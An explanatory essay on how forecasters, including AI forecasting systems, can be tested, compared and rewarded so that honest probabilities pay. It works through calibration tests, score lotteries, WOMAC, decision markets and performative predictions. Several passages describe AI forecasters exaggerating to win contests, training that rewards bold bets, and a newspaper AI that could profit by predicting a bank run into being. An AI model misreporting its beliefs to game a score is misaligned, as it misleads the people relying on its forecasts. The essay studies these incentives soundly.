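Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process, not even how often the event happens, can still give probabilities that match the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes. Testing each forecaster separately and hiring anyone who passes this calibration test therefore doesn't work as an alternative to a contest.

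One strategy that achieves this uses only the forecaster's own past errors. It allows forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts for each level. The total is positive if events at that level have happened more often than forecast, and negative if they have happened less often. The total at 0% can never be negative and the total at 100% can never be positive, so unless some level has a total of zero, the sign must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring levels.

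Suppose the total is +4 at 30% and −2 at 40%. The forecaster picks one of these two levels at random, with probability proportional to the size of the other level's total, so it picks 40% two-thirds of the time. If the event happens, the negative total probably moves towards zero, and if it doesn't, the positive total may. The two levels are so close that the expected errors nearly cancel in both cases, and over a long record the forecasts end up calibrated to within about the gap between levels. The strategy works even against an opponent who picks outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated, as long as the opponent can't see the random choice in advance.

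*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes tests open to this kind of strategy as having "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". Other tests besides calibration have this weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003, as *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) recounts, that if a test is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant expert can find a way to pass it too. One can see why by imagining a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities of the outcomes. A forecaster who knew those probabilities would be likely to pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know them can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes nearly as often, whatever the opponent chooses.

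Eran Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to every test that uses only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, which is all an ordinary record contains. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for more than the record, such as what the forecaster would have predicted after different outcomes. Restricting which theories are allowed can also help. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* constructs a test that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing if every theory must treat the order of outcomes as irrelevant. That restriction would suit repeated draws from an urn better than river levels, because soil that stays wet for weeks affects later levels.

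A calibration test is a good way to find exaggerated probabilities, but a poor way to find out whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster that passes by correcting its own errors can't do this reliably, so it may be no more useful than model A's constant 10%.

### Tests that compare forecasters

Comparing forecasters with each other makes ignorance much harder to hide. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that a test can identify the better informed of two experts, and credits this result to papers including *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein.

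The log score shows why. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities. Divide the probability that its rival gave to the whole sequence of outcomes by the true probability of that sequence. The expected value of this ratio is

Σ true probability × (rival's probability / true probability) = Σ rival's probability = 1

where the sum runs over every possible sequence. A ratio that can't be negative and averages 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. So whatever the rival does, it has at most a 1% chance of ending the test ln 100, or 4.6 points, ahead of a forecaster who knows the truth. In the valley, model B ended 9.7 points ahead of model A. If A's constant 10% had been the true probability every week, a lead that large would have had a chance of at most 1 in 16,000.

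This protection depends on requiring a clear margin. The coin-tossing forecaster could win half of its one-question contests because the highest score won, however small the lead. On the log score, a report of 100% beats an honest 90% by only 0.1 points when the event happens, far short of a 4.6-point margin. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) therefore lets a test of two experts end without a verdict. A chooser who gets no verdict can average the two forecasts or keep the current model while the record grows.

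Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated when the scorer groups the record by its rivals' forecasts. Model A, which always forecasts 10%, passes an ordinary calibration test because floods came in 10% of weeks. But A fails Feinberg and Stewart's test, because floods came in 40% of the weeks when B forecast 40% and in 2.5% of the weeks when B forecast 2.5%. B passes, because A's forecast never changes, so grouping by it leaves all the weeks together.

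Neither approach can supply knowledge that no contestant has. But when an informed forecaster takes part, comparing the others with it reveals their shortcomings. This gives the river authority another reason to keep paying for good rivals to the model it uses.

### The same effects without intent

A record full of bold bets doesn't prove that anyone tried to cheat. When many AI systems answer questions that depend on one election, the top scorer may be an overconfident system whose bias matched the result, even though no one designed it to gamble. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about developers, who can end up exploiting a benchmark's weaknesses just by trying to improve their scores on it.

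Training can have this effect too, depending on what it rewards. When Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, they scored each answer against the average of eight, which leaves the incentive for honesty mostly intact. Rewarding only the best of the eight would have created the same incentive as a contest for the top score. For an event with an 80% chance, the highest of the eight forecasts would win four times out of five, and training would keep pushing the model towards 100%. A developer who rewards honest forecasts in training but releases whichever of many versions tops a leaderboard creates a milder form of the same pressure.

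There is little direct evidence of how much AI forecasters do any of this. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues considered it unclear whether AI forecasters bet consistently on hidden causes, since the models of the time often contradicted themselves from one question to the next. Such a bet can require answering twenty related questions as if the same candidate had won, so a more consistent model would be better able to make it, whether or not anyone intended that.

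A chooser should correct past forecasts the same way whether or not the forecaster exaggerated on purpose, but intent matters for predicting what the forecaster will do next. A forecaster that exaggerates to win should stop once its pay no longer depends on winning, while one that is overconfident because of its training will continue. A chooser can test whether an AI system exaggerates to win by asking it the same unresolved questions twice, telling it once that only the top scorer will win a contract and once that every point counts equally. If its forecasts are bolder under the first instructions by more than they vary between repeated runs, the system is responding to the incentive.

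## Selection rules under which honest forecasts pay

The simplest way to keep forecasters honest is to pay each of them according to their own proper score, so that nobody gains by beating a rival. For example, the river authority could pay 100 for every point of quadratic score.

Witkowski and colleagues observe that paying every forecaster by score is rare outside experimental labs. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and paying one winner means fewer transactions and sometimes fewer legal difficulties. Paying by score also pays forecasters who know nothing, since one who says 50% every week would earn 7,500 from the authority over a hundred weeks. A risk-averse modeller has a reason to shade its forecasts towards 50%, because that forecast earns the same whatever the outcome. A job or an exclusive contract also can't be divided among all the forecasters.

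Most of these objections matter less to an authority with three modellers than to a contest with hundreds of entrants. But if the top scorer also wins a valuable contract, the payments for points must outweigh the incentive to win it.

### Why a fixed rule can't be strictly truthful

A selection rule is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. It is strictly truthful if reporting its beliefs always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than reporting anything else. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking one winner is strictly truthful.

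The proof is a counting argument. With one question and the rivals' forecasts held fixed, a report can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Among any five different reports, at least two must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of those two can report the other without changing their chance of winning. With m questions there are 2^m possible sequences of outcomes, and so 2^(2^m) sets of sequences in which a report might win. Because that number is finite and there are infinitely many possible reports, at least two different reports must again win in exactly the same cases.

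The theorem shows that some false reports do not lower a forecaster's chance of winning, which is weaker than showing that they raise it. A rule that always picks the same forecaster gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is useless because it ignores the forecasts. A rule that rewards every small improvement in a forecast has to raise the chance of winning by small amounts, which requires a random draw.

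### A lottery weighted by score

Witkowski and colleagues' first solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one question and n forecasters, it selects forecaster i with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others)

The score can be any strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score. Every forecaster starts with an equal chance of being selected, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others'. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1.

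In this formula, a forecaster's report affects only that forecaster's score, so the report that maximises its expected score also maximises its chance of winning. This holds whatever its rivals report, and even if the forecaster thinks they know more. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because with a single prize a higher chance of winning is always better.

In the earlier case, a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and faces a rival who reports 90%. The table compares an honest report with an exaggerated one. The last two columns are calculated from the forecaster's 80% belief.

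| Report | ELF chance if the event happens | ELF chance if it doesn't | Overall chance under ELF | Overall chance under top-score selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.8 |

Exaggeration quadruples the forecaster's chance of being selected under top-score selection but slightly lowers it under ELF. However, ELF's choice is close to random. If the true probability is 80%, it picks the better forecaster only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one question, no other strictly truthful rule can improve on this without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster. Their proof covers rules that treat all forecasters alike and respond smoothly to their reports.

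With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances across them, which is the same as drawing one question at random and holding the lottery on it. It stays strictly truthful even if all the questions depend on one levee. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so among a hundred forecasters, one who is always right wins at most 2% of the time. For the valley's hundred weeks, ELF would select model B with probability 34.5%, A with 33.4% and C with 32.0%.

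### One lottery per question

The second version, I-ELF (I for "independent"), holds a separate lottery on every question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points wins the prize. Small advantages add up over many questions, so the chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% if the outcomes are independent. Frongillo and colleagues study this version and call it ELF.

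I-ELF is strictly truthful only if forecasters hold independent beliefs about the questions, meaning that learning the outcome of one question, or what rivals said about it, would not change their view of another. Suppose a thousand questions all depend on the same levee, and the forecaster who believes 80% again faces a rival who says 90% every time. By its own beliefs, the forecaster has about a 34% chance of winning the most lotteries if it reports 80% throughout, and about a 48% chance if it reports 95%. With so many copies of one event, the luck of the separate draws averages out, so I-ELF behaves much like top-score selection on a single question.

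Neither version can use the log score, because a selection probability can't fall below zero and the log score has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, strictly truthful rule that treats forecasters alike always gives a higher chance of selection to the forecaster who is more accurate by an unbounded score. A scorer who wants to use the log score can restrict all forecasts to between 1% and 99% and rescale the scores to fit between 0 and 1.

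Both mechanisms are simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The organiser may publish outcomes as they arrive but should wait until every forecast is in before running the I-ELF draws, so that nobody knows who is ahead.

I-ELF needs a very long record when there are many forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues prove that

5(n − 1)/ε² × ln(4(n − 1)/δ)

questions are enough to select a forecaster within ε of the best, except with probability δ. For 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 444,000 questions. Witkowski and colleagues' original bound grows with the square of n and would require about 16 million.

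The rule needs many questions because its lottery only slightly favors better forecasters. If one forecaster is always right and 99 are always wrong, the good one has a 2% chance of winning each point and each of the others has just under 1%. After 1,000 questions, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of the 99 has more points than the perfect forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues show that, for n forecasters, a family of similar rules that award one point per question by a truthful lottery also needs a number of questions that grows at least as fast as n ln n.

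### Smoothing the choice

Frongillo and colleagues get better results with many forecasters by giving up exact honesty. They use Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of algorithms that start from top-score selection and add a penalty, the regulariser, for concentrating too much probability on a few forecasters. The algorithm chooses the selection probabilities that maximise

η × (expected total score of the selected forecaster) − penalty

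where η is the learning rate. One standard penalty gives exponential weighting, which the organiser applies once, after all the outcomes are known:

chance of selecting i = e^(η × i's total score) / sum of e^(η × total score) over all forecasters

Under top-score selection, a tiny change in one forecast can move a forecaster's chance of winning from 0 to 1. Smoothing the selection with exponential weights prevents this. One question changes a total score by at most 1, so at η = 0.0025 it changes a forecaster's weight by at most about 0.25%. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score, so a proper score again rewards honest forecasts.

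Forecasters still have some incentive to misreport. Suppose a forecaster with many rivals believes an event has an 80% chance, and the rivals' combined weight will be about the same whether or not it happens. The forecaster does best by reporting 80.02% when η is 0.0025 and about 90% when η is 1.

Frongillo and colleagues call a rule γ-approximately truthful if every report more than γ from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do. This is a stronger guarantee than one that only keeps the gain from lying small. An organiser could meet that weaker guarantee by picking the winner almost at random, and reports might still be far from beliefs. For exponential weighting, γ is 4η, or one percentage point when η is 0.0025. The guarantee assumes that forecasters consider the questions independent and would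 not revise their beliefs after seeing rivals' forecasts, so it is less general than ELF's.

With η set to ε/40, the method needs at most 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² questions. Like the bound for honest top-score selection, this bound grows logarithmically with the number of forecasters, but its constant is 100 times larger. The table gives the bounds for a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

| Forecasters | Top-score selection, if all are honest | I-ELF | Regularised selection |
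|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 819 | 5,075 | 96,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

The I-ELF bound is lower when there are fewer than about 38 forecasters, so the better-known advantage of regularised selection applies only to large contests. All these figures are upper bounds, and typical records may need fewer questions. Still, at 500 questions every two weeks, ForecastBench would take nearly 13 years to reach 166,000. After the valley's hundred weeks, regularised selection at η = 0.0025 would pick B with probability 33.5%, A with 33.3% and C with 33.1%.

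A lower η gives forecasters less reason to model their rivals, but it requires proportionally more questions. Frongillo and colleagues also show that an organiser can get similar guarantees by adding random noise to the total scores and picking the forecaster with the highest result.

The same method works when the chooser draws a forecaster every week and forecasters care about being chosen in later weeks. Over T weeks, the chooser's regret relative to the best forecaster's true beliefs is at most 2√(10T ln n). For three forecasters over a hundred weeks, that limit is 66 points, compared with 7.4 when everyone is honest. The limit becomes useful only over thousands of weeks.

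### Scoring against the most accurate peers

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or regularised selection. They think the random draw is an important reason, because organisers want the same forecasts to always produce the same winner. Their proposal, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd", 2025), is deterministic. It scores each forecast against the average forecast of the best-performing rivals instead of the outcome.

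WOMAC scores a forecaster on a question by comparing their forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters. It judges those forecasters' accuracy by real outcomes on the other questions. The score is the squared distance between the forecast and that average, and the forecaster with the lowest total score wins.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to an event whose true chance is 5%, and the event happens. The forecast's squared error is 0.88 when measured against the outcome, but only 0.0004 when measured against the best rivals' average forecast of 4%. WOMAC scores forecasts against that average, which removes much of the luck that lets weak forecasters win ordinary contests.

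The evidence that WOMAC encourages honesty is indirect. Srinivasan and colleagues analyse an ideal contest in which the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities. They prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy in this contest if all the others are honest. They assume that the questions are independent and similar, that forecasters' errors are unrelated once the truth is given, and that beliefs and errors are spread symmetrically. The counting argument against deterministic rules applies to WOMAC, which uses only forecasts and yes/no outcomes, but not to the ideal contest, because true probabilities can take infinitely many values.

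A second theorem supports the claim about luck by showing that, under similar assumptions, the best forecaster is more likely to win when forecasts are scored against a less noisy estimate of the truth. The average of the top forecasters is usually much less noisy than a 0 or a 1, but it can be biased. Suppose a flood has a 30% chance and the leading models all say 10% because they leave out a levee breach. A model that correctly says 30% gets a penalty of 0.04, while one that copies the leaders gets none. Srinivasan and colleagues doubt that contestants would end up guessing each other's forecasts, because real outcomes determine which peers count. Their answer is good when the leaders make different mistakes, but weaker when they all use the same data or follow the same market price.

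WOMAC was tested on past forecasts from two contests. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest supplied 50 questions and 1,683 people who had answered all of them. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition supplied a subset of 58 questions and 304 people, with missing answers filled in. Each trial scored everyone on between 5 and 40 randomly drawn questions, then checked how well those scores predicted squared errors on ten other questions. There were 150 trials for each number of questions drawn. In both contests, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on the ten other questions substantially better than ordinary squared errors did.

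Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best, though the exact share mattered little. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the number of forecasters, from 100 to all 1,683, also made little difference. The forecasters competed under ordinary scoring, so the results don't show how they would have behaved if WOMAC had decided the winner. Applying WOMAC to existing records avoids this uncertainty, because those forecasters had no chance to adapt to it.

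### Wagers and shared prizes

ELF's formula comes from wagering, in which forecasters bet against each other. Witkowski and colleagues credit the formula to a 2004 design by Kilgour and Gerchak. In the simplest version, everyone stakes the same amount and gets back the stake multiplied by 1 plus their own score minus the others' average score. The payments always add up to the stakes, so the organiser pays nothing.

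Suppose the makers of the valley's three models each stake 100 a week. If the river floods in a dangerous week, A gets back 37.50, B 105 and C 157.50. If it stays low that week, A gets back 147.50, B 125 and C 27.50. Over the hundred weeks, B gains about 363, A gains 26 and C loses 389.

The makers of C would probably stop wagering, because a forecaster who expects to do worse than average expects to lose money. Wagering therefore suits people who disagree about who is right and are willing to bet on it. The river authority could subsidise the stakes to keep the makers of weaker models taking part.

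Some wagering designs also fail to reward honest forecasts when forecasters think their rivals have information about the outcome. One example from Witkowski and colleagues, based on a 2008 family of mechanisms by Lambert and others, multiplies two forecasters' scores by a factor that increases with the other two's forecasts. Informed rivals give higher probabilities to events that happen, so the scores count for more when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the event has an 80% chance then does best by reporting 84.3%. This incentive to exaggerate would disappear if the rivals' forecasts were unrelated to the outcome.

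Splitting a prize in proportion to points isn't truthful for a single question, although it resembles ELF. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 50% chance, and the only rival reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster takes the whole prize with almost any report. The forecaster should therefore plan for the case where the event happens and report a high probability. Reporting the honest 50% earns an average of 71% of the prize, while reporting 80% earns 74%. Drawing a single winner with chances in proportion to points has the same flaw.

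The incentive to misreport nearly disappears when the organiser adds up points over many questions before dividing the prize, because one question then hardly changes the total. Over a hundred similar questions, a forecaster would be tempted to shift any one forecast by less than a percentage point. But skill also hardly affects the shares. In the valley, A would get 33.4% of the money, B 34.2% and C 32.4%. A fourth entrant who said 50% every week would take more than a fifth of the prize.

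Contests that use play money can avoid the first problem by awarding the prize through a lottery in which each trader's chance of winning is proportional to their account balance. If the total amount of play money is fixed, this gives traders a reason to maximise their expected balance. Giving the prize to the trader with the largest balance brings back the incentive to gamble.

### Collusion and extra entries

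Rules that reward honest individuals can still reward partners who coordinate. The papers on these mechanisms mostly consider forecasters acting alone, but we can use the formulas to calculate the results of some simple schemes. Under top-score selection, either Bob or Charlie, who reported 90% and 10% on a fair coin toss, always beats Alice. Under ELF, their combined chance of winning is 61%, less than the 67% they would have if both reported 50%.

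Partners who disagree can also gain by both reporting the average of their beliefs. If one believes 40% and the other 80%, both can report 60%, which raises their combined quadratic score by 0.08 whatever happens. Against one outsider, this increases their joint chance of being selected under ELF by only 1.3 percentage points. The scheme also works when the organiser pays by score or runs a wager. It distorts the individual forecasts but leaves their average unchanged, so it does little harm to a chooser who averages them anyway.

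Extra entries are a much greater threat to the lotteries. Under ELF, ten entries that always forecast 50% together win 89% of the time against one forecaster who is always right, because each entry starts with an equal chance. Regularised selection has the same weakness until the record is long. At η = 0.0025, the perfect forecaster would win about 10% of the time after 100 questions and 55% after 4,000. Verifying who owns each entry is therefore even more important under these rules.

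WOMAC is also vulnerable to vendors that submit several similar models, because it leaves out a forecaster's own entry when it computes the average, but not other entries by the same vendor. With a hundred entries and a 5% cutoff, each entry is scored against the average of about five others. If one vendor had six nearly identical models at the top, each would be scored against the other five, and all six would look almost perfect.

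In the table, the question counts are the bounds for 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

| Rule | Does honesty pay? | Questions needed | Collusion | Multiple entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone by score | Yes, if forecasters are neutral about risk | No single winner | Small gain from averaging | Every entry earns pay |
| Top-score selection | No | 1,520 if all are honest | Opposite bets pay | Extra entries buy extra chances |
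| ELF | Yes, even for linked questions | Never reliable, since no chance exceeds 2% | Opposite bets lose; small gain from averaging | Very weak |
| I-ELF | Yes, if beliefs about the questions are independent | 444,000 | Opposite bets can pay on linked questions | Weak until the record is long |
| Regularised selection | To within one percentage point, for independent questions and fixed beliefs | 166,000 | Little gain from opposite bets on independent questions | Weak until the record is long |
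| WOMAC | Unproven | No proven figure | Partners at the top can shift the standard | Similar entries can support each other |
| Equal-stake wagers | Yes in the simplest version, if forecasters are neutral about risk | No single winner | Small gain from averaging | Each entry needs its own stake |
| Prize shared by points | Not for one question, nearly for many | No single winner | Opposite bets lose | Every entry earns a share |

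## Forecasts about actions and forecasts that change outcomes

The river authority also wants to know what would happen if it raised the levee, or if it dredged the channel instead. The *Gaia Network* proposal depends on such what-if queries. But the authority will take only one of the two actions, so only the forecast about that action can be scored against an outcome. A forecaster can therefore misstate its forecast about the other action without lowering its score.

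### How giving advice distorts forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes that the town has a 60% chance of staying dry this season if the authority raises the levee, and a 20% chance if it dredges the channel. The authority takes the action with the higher forecast chance of keeping the town dry and pays the forecaster the quadratic score of that forecast. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 for raising the levee and 0.84 for dredging.

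The forecaster therefore earns more if the authority dredges, and can make that happen just by reporting 10% for the levee and an honest 20% for dredging. The forecaster gains 0.08 points, and the town's chance of staying dry falls from 60% to 20%. The record will contain only the honest forecast about dredging, so the forecaster would look well calibrated even after a long series of such decisions.

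Proper scores create this incentive because honest forecasts score better when the outcome is easier to predict. Dredging also gets the better log score, at −0.50 against −0.67. As Hudson (2024) recounts in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike will sometimes reward misleading advice when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the best-looking action.

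Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels the bets on actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last forecaster to trade agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance.

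Forecasters in this market earn points for improving on the previous forecast. If the last forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because it did not change the forecast for wind. If the last forecaster claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The last forecaster therefore gains by steering the company towards the action the market was most wrong about.

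### Choosing actions at random

In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed how to restore honesty. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, draws one, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action drawn. Suppose the authority takes the action with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest forecaster's expected score is then

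0.95 × (0.76/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.84/0.05) = 0.76 + 0.84 = 1.60

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster no longer cares which action the authority favours. Each forecast carries the same weight as if the authority were certain to test it. The table compares honest forecasting with the earlier lie.

| Forecasts for levee and dredging | Expected score without dividing | Expected score after dividing |
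|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% (honest) | 0.764 | 1.60 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.824 | 1.35 |

After dividing, the lie worsens the score by 0.25 points, the squared difference between 60% and 10%. The random draw isn't enough by itself, because lying is still advantageous without the division.

Every action must have some chance of being taken. If the authority would never dredge, two forecasters who disagreed only about the effects of dredging would expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule could make both of them strictly prefer to report what they believe.

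The method lowers the town's chance of staying dry from 60% to 58%, because the authority dredges 5% of the time. It also makes the scores very noisy. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies a score by 20, so an honest forecaster receives less than 1 point when the authority raises the levee but 7.2 or 19.2 points when it dredges. The standard deviation of the score is about 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 if the authority always raised the levee and scored only that forecast.

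Charging forecasters for squared errors instead of paying them quadratic scores leaves the incentives unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3. That is still about 13 times the ordinary figure, so an average score would need roughly 160 times as many decisions to be equally precise.

The largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of a bad action approaches zero, so Chen and colleagues derive the minimum probabilities from the decision maker's budget. If the largest possible payment is 100 before dividing by the action's probability, and the budget is 2,000, each action needs at least a 5% chance. With ten possible actions, the best one could then have at most a 55% chance.

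Few decision makers would keep to such a lottery. A manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster will not hire the slower one because of a random draw, and Chen and colleagues call the idea "simply not credible behavior". The method is better suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which of two wordings to use in a routine notice. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) applies it to simulated agents, which learn to pool their information through repeated choices.

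An authority that can't choose at random can collect additional forecasts and leave them sealed until it has decided. Sealed forecasts can't influence the decision, and their makers don't know which action the authority will take, so an ordinary proper score rewards honesty about every action that seems possible. The authority can't use these forecasts for this year's decision, but it can use their record to choose next year's adviser. Once it starts following that adviser, the adviser again has an incentive to mislead.

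### Paying for the result

The authority can also ask one forecaster to recommend an action and pay more if the action succeeds. If a dry season is worth 10 million to the town and earns the forecaster 1% of that, the forecaster expects 60,000 from recommending the levee and 20,000 from recommending dredging. This payment rewards a good recommendation but not an accurate probability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows how to get both an honest forecast and a good recommendation by selling the forecaster shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the town stays dry, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 at the start of the purchase to 1 when the forecaster has bought a full share. A forecaster who thinks the town has a 60% chance of staying dry buys until the price reaches 0.6, which reveals its forecast. It pays 0.18 for 0.6 of a share, which is worth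 0.36 on average, so its expected profit is 0.18. Recommending dredging, which it gives a 20% chance of keeping the town dry, would bring an expected profit of only 0.02.

For a yes/no result, this is equivalent to awarding the ordinary quadratic score plus one point if the town stays dry. An honest forecaster then expects a score of 1 + p², which is 1.36 for the levee and 1.04 for dredging. The bonus breaks the symmetry between success and failure that Othman and Sandholm's proof requires.

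However, the authority can't use such a scheme to obtain every detail it might want. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, besides rewarding a good recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Suppose the best action has four equally likely results and a worse action always has the same bad result. A Brier-type score for predicting the exact result would give an honest forecaster 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the worse one. Any extra reward for predicting such details correctly gives the forecaster a reason to recommend predictable actions.

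Paying for results also requires the authority to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. A drowned wetland, for example, is hard to price, even though a dry town may be easy. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several forecasters, nobody should be able to profit from the project's failure by selling shares short. The authority also never learns what the forecasters could have found out or what finding it out would cost them, so in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* they look for the payment scheme that minimises the authority's worst-case regret.

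Some forecasters have a stake in the decision. If the forecaster's parent company would earn 50,000 from a dredging contract, a small payment for accuracy won't give the forecaster enough reason to report honestly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for this situation. In principle, the authority could compensate the forecaster for losing the contract, so that it no longer cared which action the authority took. But the authority would have to know how much the contract was worth to the forecaster, who has a reason to exaggerate, so it is easier to hire someone without a stake.

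### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even an honest forecaster can answer the wrong question about an action. In an invented example, a conditional forecast gives the chance of a flood in weeks when the authority opens the relief gate, while a causal forecast gives the chance of a flood if the authority were to open the gate this week, whatever its usual reasons. The two differ because the authority mostly opens the gate when it is already worried about a flood.

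| Weeks | Authority opens the gate | Flood chance, gate open | Flood chance, gate shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain upstream (20% of weeks) | 90% of the time | 40% | 60% |
| Other weeks (80%) | 5% of the time | 2% | 3% |
| All weeks | 22% of the time | 33% | 4% |

Opening the gate reduces the chance of a flood by a third in both kinds of week. Yet a perfect conditional forecaster who doesn't know about the rain will say 33% if the gate opens and 4% if it stays shut. That forecaster can have an excellent record, but an authority that took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of opening the gate would keep it shut and cause more floods. The rain affects both the decision and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

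A random draw solves this problem too, because if the authority opened the gate by lot, opening it would no longer be a sign of heavy rain. The correct conditional forecasts would then be 9.6% with the gate open and 14.4% with it shut. Where a draw is impossible, the question can specify the rain, the soil moisture and anything else that influences the decision. It should not specify the water level after the gate opens, because the gate has its effect partly by changing that level.

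Ten such yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but not for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, directs customers to a separate function when they control the condition. It is sensible to separate the causal question, but a system's record on ordinary conditional questions is weak evidence of how well it answers causal ones.

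Some evidence suggests that AI systems have struggled even with conditional forecasts. According to an Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully grasp the concept. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were preparing a new benchmark.

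This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the systems it describes are old by the field's standards. Between 2025 and 2026, AI forecasters nearly caught up with Metaculus' professionals on ordinary questions, so their conditional forecasts may have improved too. Until the new results arrive, a buyer has little reason to assume that a good record on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones.

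Causal forecasts are harder to check because nobody can rerun the same week with the gate shut. The institute plans to get around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how it changes the chances of each result. They can then test ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts about the same game. The real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, so the differences in score between the three kinds of forecast will be more informative than the scores themselves, though even those differences may not carry over to floods or elections.

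### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast can also change the event it is about. When John McCarthy described proper scoring rules in 1956, he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast could influence the event (*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025). Researchers call forecasts that break this assumption performative.

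Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen it. The table also gives the expected quadratic scores.

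| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The system gets its best expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run very likely. Among the self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well, although publishing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and publishing 90% probably ruins it. A system that always published 90% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, so its record would not show the harm its forecasts caused.

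Forecasters can also gain by misreporting when only one forecast would match the true chance once published. Suppose that forecast is 30%, and each extra percentage point in the published forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 23.3%, which makes the true chance 28.7%. A small move away from the honest forecast adds little penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The gain from making the event more predictable grows in proportion to the move, so it outweighs the penalty when the move is small.

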